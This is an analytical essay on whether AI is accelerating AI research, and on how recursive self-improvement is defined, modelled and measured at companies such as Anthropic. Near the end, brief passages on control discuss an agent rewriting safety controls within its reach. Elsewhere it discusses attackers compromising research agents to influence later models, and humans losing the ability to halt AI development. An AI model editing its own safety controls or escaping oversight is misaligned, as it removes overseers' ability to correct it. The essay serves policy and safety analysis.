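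METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Human researchers were still in control and used AI mainly as an assistant. METR had criticized the February argument for missing this situation.

The investigation also shows that self-reported productivity gains can differ greatly from the pace of progress. Employees who used the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. In a March poll of 130 people on research teams, the median answer for Mythos Preview was about four times. Even if both figures are accurate, they measure individual productivity rather than how quickly models improve, which also depends on computing power and on how much the extra work matters.

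Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the review. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes her as saying that, on her reading of METR's findings and Anthropic's policy, the company already appeared to have crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, was more cautious. In a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's findings but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its own policy.

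### Channels, value and outside suppliers

None of the published figures on AI's share of the work can be used to calculate how much progress came from each channel. If Claude leads a quarter of Anthropic's research, for example, most of the resulting progress could come from better data, better training code or better scaffolding. Forecasters need to know which, because some channels have much less room left for improvement than others.

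Another problem with the code figures is that they mix research with the company's other work. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Such fixes help customers and may help researchers who use the same systems, but they do not make the next model more intelligent. When merged lines are tallied, they still count the same as equally long changes to the training code.

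Some AI-written code may even create work. Anthropic found that human code review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the code, and it now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change. It estimated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot site.

The figures do not include work done outside the company. Anthropic gets its chips from other firms. If AI helps one of them design a better chip, Anthropic can train better models without any change in the share of research that Claude leads. The same is true if a supplier uses AI to write training tasks that Anthropic buys. Epoch AI's phases include operating hardware, but a company that classifies its own staff's work will still miss the chip designer's work. A company such as Google, which designs some of its own chips, could record more of this work, but its figures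 would then not be comparable with Anthropic's.

Outside investigators can examine the channels more closely, but they may not be able to publish what they find. McCandlish defended Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by arguing that an account of exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. His argument is plausible, and it may also explain why companies prefer to publish measures of autonomy. Competitors would learn very little about how to build a better model from a figure for how much work Claude leads, but they could use a breakdown by channel to decide where to look for improvements.

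## Where recursive self-improvement begins

Agents do much of the research at Anthropic and OpenAI, but the companies describe their progress toward RSI differently. Anthropic, which reserves the term RSI for an AI that builds its successor with full autonomy, wrote in its June 2026 essay, "We are not there yet." OpenAI has written that it sees "early signs" of RSI in today's systems, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

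Most of this difference comes from the definitions. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham (2026) collects sixty years of terms for fast AI progress and finds that later writers adopted few of them. RSI is one of the few, which makes it easy to miss that people mean different things by it. Jack Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's essay, distinguished two meanings in his newsletter the same month. In "maximalist" RSI, an AI designs its successor by itself, while in "prosaic" RSI, AI companies become more productive and the gains compound.

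Five tests cover most of the boundaries that people draw between RSI and ordinary AI-assisted progress:

| Test | What has to be true | What would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | AI did some of the work on a later model | People built the model without AI |
| Persistence | The gain becomes part of the next system | An agent restarts a training run that crashed overnight |
| Compounding | The next system is better at making improvements | A new kernel only makes training 1 per cent cheaper |
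| Autonomy | AI needs no human direction | AI writes all the code for experiments that people chose |
| Self-sustaining feedback | Progress accelerates without growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips | Each gain leads to another half as large |

The tests can't be ranked from weakest to strongest, because a loop can sustain itself while people direct it, and a fully autonomous loop can run out of improvements.

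### Any contribution to a later model

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) uses the loosest definition of RSI on his blog: "when AI systems help train their successors". Some leading AI companies similarly count any AI feedback into model improvement, while others require full autonomy. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, a September 2026 Associated Press article published by the Los Angeles Times, describes this split.

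John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that a kind of RSI has been going on for years, because developers use one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. He also said that attempts to get models to train and improve new AI systems had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. On his view, we can infer little about how fast AI will improve from the fact that RSI has been going on for years.

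Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, calls this pattern "weak recursion" in *Iron Makes Iron*, meaning that a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. Ball argues that this is the historical norm and no reason to ban the use of AI in AI research. Yampolskiy's similar term, "weak self-improvement", refers instead to a program that gets better by a fixed method.

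The comparison with railways leaves out that AI now does some of the work of figuring out how to improve AI, if only on problems that people have specified. Better rails moved more steel, but people still had to work out how to improve steel. Ball accepts that weak recursion could bring faster gains over the coming year than any so far, so even on his account "weak" doesn't imply small gains.

An older scheme with four categories shows how much the contribution test includes. A forum user proposed it online when AI was suggesting a little over 3 per cent of Google's new code. In the first category, machine learning improves the inputs to machine learning, for example by cutting a data centre's energy costs or the cost of collecting training data. In the second, it helps researchers, for example by suggesting code. In the third, it replaces parts of their work, such as cleaning data or searching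 for network structures. In the fourth, direct recursion, a system learns from its own output, as AlphaGo did by playing against itself.

All four categories pass the contribution test. The division shows clearly that AI can help without modifying a model, but it does not record growth within a category. A model that suggests 3 per cent of a company's code and one that writes 80 per cent both count as aids to researchers, provided people still decide what the code is for. The contributor also thought that direct recursion, the category closest to the classic idea of RSI, had not yet generalised beyond cases like AlphaGo. The examples that looked most like RSI were therefore doing little for AI development, and less than the mundane ones.

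### Gains that persist and compound

Much of the help that AI gives has no lasting effect. An agent that restarts a crashed training run may save a day, but its work does not change the next model. If the agent instead writes a better data filter and the company keeps it, the filter improves every later model.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* requires this kind of persistence. It defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system improving its own architecture, training process or code, then using the improved version to make further improvements, which creates "a compounding feedback loop". OpenAI's definition is slightly weaker. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) summarises it as AI helping to develop more capable systems "that can contribute to further advances". A successor that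 contributed only as much as the previous model would fit OpenAI's wording, but the improvements would not compound. Both definitions allow people to be involved in the loop.

According to *2027*, a personal newsletter post, Google co-founder Sergey Brin has also used the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for researchers and models working together on the next models. The post quotes him as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". It also says that chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors two weeks later that AI was already speeding up Google's training and releases.

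In October 2026, the research organisation RAND published *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Sarma and colleagues distinguish the automation of AI research, which they say is under way, from RSI, which would begin when AI systems contribute to their own improvement. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a model that writes training code for its successor does both. Their taxonomy covers the broader category of "RSI-relevant activity", so an analyst can classify a company's work without first deciding whether RSI has begun.

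Sarma and colleagues also point out that no leading AI company or chip vendor systematically reports how much of its research it has automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how far improvements in its models trace back to ideas from AI. The last figure would be the most useful for judging persistence. A company may know that AI wrote a piece of code but not whether the idea behind it came from a model or from an engineer's prompt.

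Research agents inside a laboratory have access to its most sensitive code, data and models. Harm can therefore persist too, and Sarma and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromised one of these agents could subtly influence later AI systems. This danger requires only contribution and persistence, so a security team cannot wait until a system passes the stricter tests to guard against it.

### No human direction

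Anthropic's definition and Ball's "strong recursion" both make autonomy the boundary. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor. Ball says that, as far as anyone knows, no technology has ever done this. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, described autonomous RSI to the Associated Press as an AI that designs the next version of itself, then the next, and so on. He stressed that AI works much faster than people, so progress should quicken as it takes over more of the work.

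Elon Musk has made the boldest public claims about approaching this point. In March 2026 he said of xAI's Grok models that "every successive model is built by the one before it" and that people were gradually leaving the process. He said the process might be fully automated by the end of the year, and would be no later than 2027. Taken at face value, his first claim would pass the contribution test and probably the persistence test. The claim is hard to assess further because "built by" could describe anything from writing code to choosing the whole design, and the Associated Press article gives no measurements from xAI.

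Autonomy also comes in degrees. Ajeya Cotra of METR has proposed milestones based on what would happen to a sector if its people or its machines disappeared. Cunningham quotes three. At adequacy, machines can just barely keep producing without any people. At parity, losing the AIs would slow progress more than losing all the people. At supremacy, removing the people would speed up progress.

Suppose a laboratory makes 10 units of progress a year with both its people and its AIs. Its AIs have reached adequacy if it would make 1 unit without the people. They have reached parity if it would make 4 without the people and 3 without the AIs, and supremacy if it would make more than 10 without the people. An AI could meet Anthropic's definition at adequacy, because it could build a successor alone, though perhaps ten times more slowly than the laboratory does now. Reaching adequacy would matter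 less for the pace of progress than the period before it, when people and AI together may already be moving very quickly. It would matter much more for control, because nobody could then stop AI development just by withdrawing human labour.

### Feedback that sustains acceleration

The self-sustaining test ignores who does the work and asks how strongly one gain leads to the next. In September 2026 Mikhail Burtsev, of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, gave it a precise form in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. His model treats RSI as a property of a whole research system, which can include people. Its reproduction number, which has a threshold of 1, is

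$$\mathcal{R}_{AI} = \frac{\chi\,a}{\sigma}$$

Here $a$ is the potential gain in research productivity from a small improvement in AI capability, $\chi$ is the fraction of this gain that remains after testing, review and integration into a later system, and $\sigma$ measures how much harder the same improvement makes further progress.

Suppose $a$ is 0.2 and $\sigma$ is 0.15. If half the potential gain survives the development process, the reproduction number is 0.67. If the company improves its code review and testing so that nine-tenths survives, the number rises to 1.2. The company would have crossed the threshold without a more intelligent AI model, and people could still be doing the reviewing, so under these assumptions autonomy is not necessary for crossing it. Autonomy is not sufficient either, because a highly autonomous agent whose work mostly failed its tests would have a low $\chi$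 and might stay below the threshold.

Burtsev's equation for the growth rate $\lambda$ of a small extra gain shows why a crossing could go unnoticed:

$$\lambda + v\sigma = v\sigma\,\mathcal{R}_{AI}\,e^{-\lambda\tau}$$

where $v$ is the pace of research and $\tau$ the delay before an improvement returns as better research. With $v\sigma$ at 1 per year, a reproduction number of 1.2 and a delay of six months, an extra gain takes about five and a half years to double. A company could hire more people and buy more chips to speed this up, since both raise $v$, but in the simplest version of the model that would leave the reproduction number unchanged. The extra gain could not double faster than about every 1.9 years unless the company also shortened its development cycle.

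Whether feedback is self-sustaining also depends on where the boundary of the system is drawn. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own feedback, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's advances through published research, staff who change jobs and shared tools. Each company alone is below the threshold of 1, but the pair has a reproduction number of 1.1. An investigator who audited the companies separately would miss that their combined feedback was self-sustaining.

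Burtsev's model is a way to organise measurements, and he offers its scenarios as demonstrations, not forecasts. Estimates of how close the real loop is to its threshold vary widely. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that the loop has roughly 10 to 20 per cent of the strength it needs to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration puts the software loop at a little under 60 per cent. Naam says that he could be wrong and thinks the field needs better data, which the gap between these estimates also suggests.

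### Why researchers disagree about what comes next

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a closed workshop for a day and a half with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that participants often talked past one another because they pictured automation differently. The report describes four pictures, which give different combinations of autonomy and self-sustaining feedback:

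| Picture | What happens | Autonomy | Self-sustaining feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI takes over more and more of the work, and its gains compound | Yes | Yes |
| Fizzle | AI takes over more and more of the work, but capabilities level off | Possibly | No |
| Amdahl's law | AI speeds up some tasks, and the others hold back the whole | No | No |
| Expanding pie | Progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do | No | Possibly |

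People debating autonomy can easily overlook the fizzle scenario, in which AI might do nearly all the research and still find too few improvements for the computing power it uses. In the expanding pie scenario, by contrast, research may go very fast while people remain central to it.

Toner and colleagues conclude that new evidence may not settle which picture is right. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress could see a deep limit, while people who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools. When AI automates more tasks, people who expect slow progress can reply that those tasks were unusually easy to specify and check. Because each side has a reason to expect that contrary evidence will soon reverse, agreeing on a measurement in advance is more useful than arguing about each new result.

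*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports a similar division among researchers interviewed in August and September 2025. Of the 182 researchers invited, 25 agreed to talk for 40 to 60 minutes. Eleven worked or had worked at a frontier AI company, nine were in academia, and the rest came from other companies and non-profit organisations.

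Seventeen researchers described roughly the same path, from coding assistants to agents that handle parts of a project and then to systems that run complete research cycles. Their predictions diverged after that. Researchers at the frontier companies generally took explosive growth more seriously than the academics did. This could reflect what they see at work, but people who expect AI to be transformative are also more likely to join these companies.

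Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That share is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers with phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and ten through referrals and professional contacts, so the sample leans towards people already interested in the subject. The interviews also took place before agents wrote most of the code at companies like Anthropic.

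The paper uses two boundaries. Its abstract states that AI systems "have not yet been able to recursively improve", but the interviewers asked about systems that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models. They had deliberately loosened Eth and Davidson's definition, which requires a system to be able to replace any remote researcher. A participant who expected systems to meet the looser definition soon was therefore not necessarily predicting full automation.

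Participants disagreed about whether governments should set "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response if an AI crossed them, but almost all favoured more transparency. Many also expected companies to keep their best research models for internal use. The abstract puts the number at 17 of 25, but a chart shows only 10 of the 20 participants who had a clear view. If companies do this, outsiders will have trouble applying any of the five tests.

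### What companies could measure

Outsiders could ask for several kinds of evidence. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking how much computing power goes to AI-designed experiments compared with human-designed ones, how often people intervene, and the share of improvements for which an AI would deserve to be first author. Others have proposed tracking how AI companies use AI, how the companies' researchers spend their time, and how much AI help speeds up later work. Companies could share the most commercially sensitive figures only with auditors or key government officials.

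Of these measures, interventions provide evidence about autonomy, and first authorship provides evidence about contribution. Neither shows whether feedback can sustain itself. To test that, an investigator would have to follow improvements through several generations of models. Tests of what AI can do may also give little warning of full automation. Toner and colleagues rank research tasks from engineering at the bottom, through experiments and ideas, to strategy at the top, and point out that evidence on the highest tasks may appear only shortly before full automation.

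### Anthropic's test of a doubled pace

Anthropic's safety policy uses a test based on the speed of progress and does not use the term RSI. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the version in force since July 2026 has two conditions. The first is that the company observes or expects progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that the acceleration is plausibly attributable to AI that automates research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

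Estimates moved towards the threshold during the autumn. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary follows them from at least 1.5 times the old pace in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, to about 1.7 in a later card, to 1.9 from METR. METR's figure is less certain than this progression implies. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how analysts treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's overall range as 1.3 to 3.

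Anthropic's latest findings differ for a single model and for the company as a whole. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic says it does not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, in an amendment to its prospectus, it said it had determined that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that these findings can both be true, since the card assesses one model and the prospectus assesses the direction of the company's research. The policy's phrase "observe or expect" allows the second kind of assessment.

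Doubling overall progress takes far more than a doubling of researchers' productivity. Suppose better software normally supplies a share $s$ of progress and growth in training compute supplies the rest. If the growth in compute stays the same, software progress has to run faster by a factor of

$$m = 1+\frac{1}{s}$$

With $s$ between a half and two-thirds, $m$ is between 3 and 2.5, which matches Cotra's estimate. If experiments and labour matter equally and the computing power for experiments is fixed, labour has to become $m^2$ times as productive. Allowing for uncertainty in the speed-up, Cotra gets a range of 4 to 9, and raises it to perhaps 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. This is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, but both numbers are very rough, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

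The word "sustained" also matters, because one large improvement can temporarily double the pace. Suppose that software efficiency is proportional to all the research done so far, and that both have been tripling every year. If a one-time improvement in AI then made all later research ten times as productive, software progress would run at 2.8 times the old pace in the first year, 1.2 times in the second and 1.1 times in the third. Anthropic's faster pace had lasted about a year when METR measured it, so the measurement alone is not enough to tell a single jump from a loop that keeps getting stronger.

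The cause is also hard to identify. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Ball replies that Anthropic's agents run on inference compute, the computing power used to run trained models, which has also grown enormously. Running more copies of the same agent gets more research done without making AI any better at research. The added output could count as work done by AI, but it would not be evidence of compounding.

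### Five answers for one company

Anthropic is the clearest case of a company whose model writes most of its code. The tests give different answers:

| Test | Does Anthropic pass? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Yes | Claude writes most of the company's code |
| Persistence | Almost certainly | The code remains in systems that later models depend on |
| Compounding | Probably | Staff report larger productivity gains with newer models |
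| Autonomy | No | People still direct the research |
| Self-sustaining feedback | Unknown | Estimates of the loop's strength differ severalfold |

The compounding result rests mainly on staff reports. The Indian Express notes that the 12-fold figure for the most capable internal model was double what employees had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Newer models seem to be better research assistants, but such self-reports are unreliable. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from AI's earlier work rather than from human ideas and additional chips. A swap test, in which similar research teams with equal budgets use either an older or a newer Claude, would provide stronger evidence.

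There is little dispute about autonomy. In a statement that ETV Bharat reprinted, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

People who disagree about whether RSI has begun at Anthropic can therefore both be right, if one means that Claude helps build better versions of Claude that in turn give more help, and the other means that Claude can't build its successor without people. They could agree on every figure in METR's report. They would disagree about the facts only in the last row of the table, where both claims go beyond the evidence. Before he joined OpenAI, Ball made a related point in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, writing that the automation of AI research was unlikely to happen in one recognisable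 event and in an important sense was already happening.

Anthropic's policy now applies before AI meets the company's strict definition of recursive self-improvement. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may be able to in the near future. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, Anthropic will nevertheless wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The post objects that Anthropic exempts safety work from its 14-day rule and decides for itself what counts as safety work.

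In Burtsev's model, these waits lengthen the delay $\tau$. If the development cycle takes six months, a 14-day wait lowers the maximum growth rate of a self-sustaining loop by about 7 per cent, and a wait of 60 to 90 days lowers it by a quarter to a third. The waits don't change the reproduction number, so a loop that could sustain itself without them still could. But people would have more time to examine each model before it helped to build the next.

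## The same six examples under every scheme

Classification schemes usually come with examples that suit them, so sorting the same six cases under all the main schemes is a harder test. In the table, SPADE represents self-play, Anthropic is the company whose model writes most of its code, and "field" means ecosystem-wide improvement. The last column uses Epoch AI's scale. At AL3, AI works under close human direction, and at AL4 it does most of a task under supervision. A dagger (†) marks a cell where the scheme allows two classifications.

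| Example | Bostrom's components | What gets better | Yampolskiy's levels | Forethought's loops | DeepMind's types | 2026 survey grid | Autonomy level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Algorithms, hardware † | Successor, field † | Weak | Software, chip technology † | Genetic | Research process; human on the loop | AL3, AL4 † |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Algorithms, content † | Itself | Weak, strong † | Software | Genetic, memetic † | Deployment; human on the loop | AL4 |
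| SPADE | Algorithms, content † | Itself | Weak | Software | Memetic | Training; on the loop or closed † | AL4 |
| Anthropic's code | Algorithms, content † | Successor | None | Software | Genetic, memetic † | Research process; in or on the loop † | AL3, AL4 † |
| Chip layout | Hardware | Field | Weak | Chip technology | Genetic | None | AL4, none † |
| Reinvested revenue | Hardware | Field | None | None | None | None | None |

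Some of these placements come from the people who proposed the schemes, such as Chen and colleagues, who put AlphaEvolve under automated research and self-play under training. The other placements apply published definitions, and a few are debatable. For example, AlphaEvolve is at AL3 if the task includes the expert's preparation, which *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes, and at AL4 if the task includes only the search.

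Of the 42 cells, 21 have one answer, 14 have two and 7 have none. Classifying by which system gets better gives a clear answer for five of the six examples. Bostrom's components give a clear answer only for the two examples that are purely about chips, because trained weights and agent code are each part algorithm and part content.

### How the examples move between categories

Forethought's scheme puts AlphaEvolve's training kernel under software and its simplified circuit under chip technology. Genewein and colleagues group the two together because both are designs for AI systems. The split is useful to a forecaster, since the circuit could not be used until a new chip was made. Grouping them is more useful to someone checking AlphaEvolve's search method, because that method produced both results and a flaw in it could affect both.

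AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula fits less well. It had about the same effect as buying 0.7 per cent more machines, but it didn't involve building any chips. Genewein and colleagues' genetic type is broad enough to include the formula, because it covers whatever affects how efficiently a system turns computing into capability. Google, however, uses the formula like an ordinary tool.

Some labels would stay the same even if AlphaEvolve did nothing for AI. Engineers have also used it to speed up fully homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it. That work has the same place on the survey grid and the same autonomy level as the Gemini kernel. Chen and colleagues list the encryption work among cases of AI output feeding back into AI infrastructure. The encryption code runs on AI chips, but making it faster doesn't train a better model.

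SPADE counts as software under Forethought's scheme, data under DeepMind's and training-time improvement under the survey's. These classifications are compatible, and each draws attention to a different risk. A forecaster who files SPADE under software will ask how long a training run takes. Someone who files it under data will ask where new material comes from, which matters because SPADE's tasks became near copies of one another without human documents. The survey's category leads to research on when such training fails. Chen and colleagues cite a study that found self-play normally collapses unless developers control what enters the training set and tie the reward to something real.

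Five of the seven schemes leave out reinvested revenue. Yampolskiy excludes bought hardware, Forethought's loops need AI to do the work, and the survey and the autonomy scale cover only methods and research tasks. Genewein and colleagues discuss AI's economic returns only as something that could offset the rising cost of scaling, and add that it is hard to predict how those returns feed back into effective compute. If a company doubled its training budget with money from AI sales, an analyst using any of these five schemes would therefore record no improvement.

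### The questions behind the schemes

The seven schemes ask five questions between them:

| Question | Schemes that ask it | Two cases with different answers |
|---|---|---|
| What changes? | Bostrom, Forethought, DeepMind, the survey's first axis | SPADE adds data; AlphaEvolve's kernel is code |
| Which AI gets better? | The three targets | The Darwin Gödel Machine improves itself; Claude's code improves a later Claude |
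| Does the improver improve? | Yampolskiy | Hyperagents can rewrite its improvement procedure; AlphaEvolve's search stays fixed |
| What do people still do? | The survey's second axis, the autonomy levels | Nobody intervened in A-Evolve-Training for weeks; engineers direct Claude |
| How soon can the gain speed up research? | Forethought | A kernel takes days to install; a circuit needs a new chip |

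The answers to the first four questions can vary almost independently. For example, an agent can edit code with or without people approving the edits. The answer to the last question, the delay, depends partly on what changes, because chips take longer to make than code. But the delay can also differ within one kind of change. A new tool can help an agent the same day, while new pre-training data only helps once the next model is trained.

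### Which labels translate

A label translates into another scheme if every case with that label gets the same classification in the other scheme, so a single counterexample rules out a translation.

Several categories in one scheme always fall under a single category in another, but the reverse doesn't hold. Everything Bostrom classes as algorithms or content is software in Forethought's scheme, as are DeepMind's memetic and cooperative improvements. Forethought's chip technology is always hardware in Bostrom's scheme. It is also always genetic in DeepMind's, because Genewein and colleagues count both chip designs and manufacturing processes as designs.

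None of these mappings between schemes can be reversed, because a single label can cover examples that another scheme separates. Software includes both SPADE, which is memetic, and AlphaEvolve's kernel, which is genetic. Hardware includes both chip layout, which belongs to one of Forethought's loops, and reinvested revenue, which belongs to none. To sort genetic improvements into Forethought's loops, an analyst also has to know whether the design is for a chip. An analyst could therefore fill in all three schemes from a record of what changed, but would lose information by keeping only the labels.

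Loop closure depends on who checks the work, while the autonomy level also depends on who chooses it. The two scales still look similar. Chen and colleagues' example of a human in the loop is AI-assisted coding, which is roughly AL3. A human on the loop is close to AL4, and a closed loop seems to match AL5. A-Evolve-Training is an exception. Its loop was closed because nobody reviewed its work, but it doesn't qualify as AL5 because people had set its objective.

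Chen and colleagues also map their survey onto the stages in Anthropic's essay. They place most of the literature at the stages of coding agents and autonomous agents, and automated research near the final stage, in which AI builds its successor. Nearly all of these papers fall under the label "human on the loop", which therefore covers at least two of Anthropic's stages.

Yampolskiy's levels don't translate into any of the other schemes. AlphaEvolve, SPADE and chip layout all count as weak self-improvement, but they differ in what changes and how soon the change can help.

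The degree of autonomy doesn't show how fast progress is either, and a better measure of AI's contribution might not show it. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing how much progress would speed up with 1 per cent more human researchers and with 1 per cent more AI researchers. The transition to AI-driven progress starts when the AI effect exceeds a tenth of the human effect and ends when it exceeds nine-tenths. If 1 per cent more human researchers would speed progress up by 0.5 per cent, the transition runs from an AI effect of 0.05 per cent to one of 0.45 per cent. They call these cut-offs arbitrary, and say that progress could become twice as fast over the transition or a hundred times as fast. Two companies could therefore be equally far through the transition but progressing at very different speeds.

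### Counting one kernel twice

Suppose a new kernel cuts a model's training time from 10 days to 8 on the same chips. Training still takes the same number of operations, but the chips spend less time idle. The company can do 1.25 times as much training in the same time.

The software team measures efficiency by training time and reports a 1.25-fold improvement from better code. The infrastructure team measures computing by the operations that the chips actually perform each month, which have also risen 1.25-fold. An analyst who wants effective compute multiplies software efficiency by computing:

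$$1.25 \times 1.25 \approx 1.56$$

The company seems to have gained 56 per cent instead of 25. The mistake squares every gain, so the error grows with each kernel. After four such kernels, the true improvement is about 2.4-fold and the reported one is about 6-fold.

Each team's figure is correct, so double counting is easy to miss when the figures come from different sources. For example, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that training a model to match GPT-2 became 700 times faster. That estimate measures training time, so it already includes the gains from faster kernels, and multiplying it by growth in the operations performed would count those gains again.

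An analyst can count the kernel consistently in two ways. One is to measure computing by what the chips could do at full capacity, which counts the kernel only as better software. The other is to measure computing by operations performed and software by the number of operations a model needs, which counts the kernel only as more computing. The second method puts code on the hardware side, which is awkward for anyone using Forethought's loops, since a forecaster could mistake a quick software gain for slow progress in chips.

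### Missing a gain from data

Now suppose a company merges a million lines of code in a quarter, of which its model wrote 800,000. The model also writes a 500-line program that produces 50,000 training problems with reliable checks. Thanks to these problems, the next model reaches the old one's score with half as much training computing, which amounts to a doubling of effective compute. The model's share of the merged code becomes

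$$\frac{800{,}500}{1{,}000{,}500} = 80.01\%$$

The measure has risen by a hundredth of a percentage point. If the company had bought the same problems from human experts, the measure would have stayed at 80 per cent. It is therefore almost the same whether AI does all of the quarter's most valuable work or none of it.

In practice the change might be zero. Anthropic's published share counts lines merged into production, so it would exclude a script that a researcher ran once and never merged. It would also exclude data written as code, such as SPADE's training environments, which are Python programs used in a training run and not added to the company's codebase.

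An index that rates research tasks would do better, because preparing data is one of those tasks. But it would give that task the same rating whether the new data doubled effective compute or made no difference. To detect the gain, the company would have to train comparable models with the old and new data.

### Choosing a scheme for the job

Forethought's loops are a good starting point for forecasting the speed of self-improvement, because they group work by how long a round takes and what has to be automated first. The groups also suggest what a developer in a hurry would do. Davidson and colleagues expect it to begin with scaffolding and other quick post-training changes, then turn to chip designs that existing factories can produce, while looking for ways to shorten the slower steps. A forecast also needs a variable for investment, which several takeoff models include, and preferably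 one for data.

Forethought's scheme is nearly useless for comparing agents because it puts the Darwin Gödel Machine and SPADE in the same loop. The machine-learning surveys are more suitable because they describe an agent's parts. Chen, Zhu and Zheng offer a particularly practical list of questions: whether a change corrects only the current answer, persists into later tasks, alters the improver, or alters the test of success. A system can do several of these, so it doesn't have to fit a single category. SPADE, for example, makes persistent changes to its weights and also writes the scoring rules for its own training tasks.

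Describing what an agent changes does not show that the change helps. Chen, Zhu and Zheng separate five claims that a study might make: the final system is better, gains build up over the rounds, a rerun produces gains again, a later improver beats an earlier one, and that advantage keeps growing. The first three can hold even if the improver never changes. A fair comparison also needs a baseline that uses the same amount of computing for ordinary search with the original agent, because otherwise a system could win just by making more attempts.

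Safety thresholds should not depend on the channel. If a company had to stop when AI-written code doubled its pace of progress, it could get the same acceleration from AI-generated data without crossing the threshold. A limit on the overall pace avoids this because it counts the combined effect of every channel, including any that nobody listed. Such a limit takes effect late, so a company also needs autonomy tests. Those tests alone would miss the acceleration before full automation that METR (2026) warned about.

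Depth also matters, because a slow system that can rewrite its own safety controls may be more dangerous than a fast one that can't. Chen and colleagues cite an argument that an agent with enough access to the software it runs in could change any safety control located there, so the control has to sit outside the agent's reach. A threshold should therefore also cover what an agent has permission to edit. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model becoming reliable at judging research directions would be another warning sign. That would remove part of the reason people are still needed, though the model might still be unable to come up with good directions itself.

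A reporting rule has to work for cases that nobody has classified yet. A form that asked companies to pick one category would produce arbitrary answers, because a third of the cells in the first table contain two categories. A better form would ask for the facts about each major improvement: what changed, who proposed it, who approved it, which later models inherited it, and how much it helped, in a stated unit. Regulators could then work out most of the labels. The form would also need a separate line for chips bought with AI revenue.

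DeepMind's memetic type helps identify computing that a reporting rule could easily miss. Suppose companies must report any training run that uses more than 2 units of computing. One company uses 3 units to have its current model reason through hard problems, then 1 unit to train a successor on the answers. The new model took 4 units in total, but the company reports nothing. Chen and colleagues cite an analysis of this shift from training to inference, and note that outsiders have more trouble observing it when the company feeds the results back into its own training. A rule could avoid this omission by also counting the computing used to produce training data.

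Checking the reports is harder than designing the form. Anthropic says it would like the world to have the option of a verified pause, but that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Chen and colleagues found almost no technical work on how a developer could prove that a training loop is not improving past an agreed limit. Until such methods exist, a regulator can require these figures but will often have to take the company's word for them.
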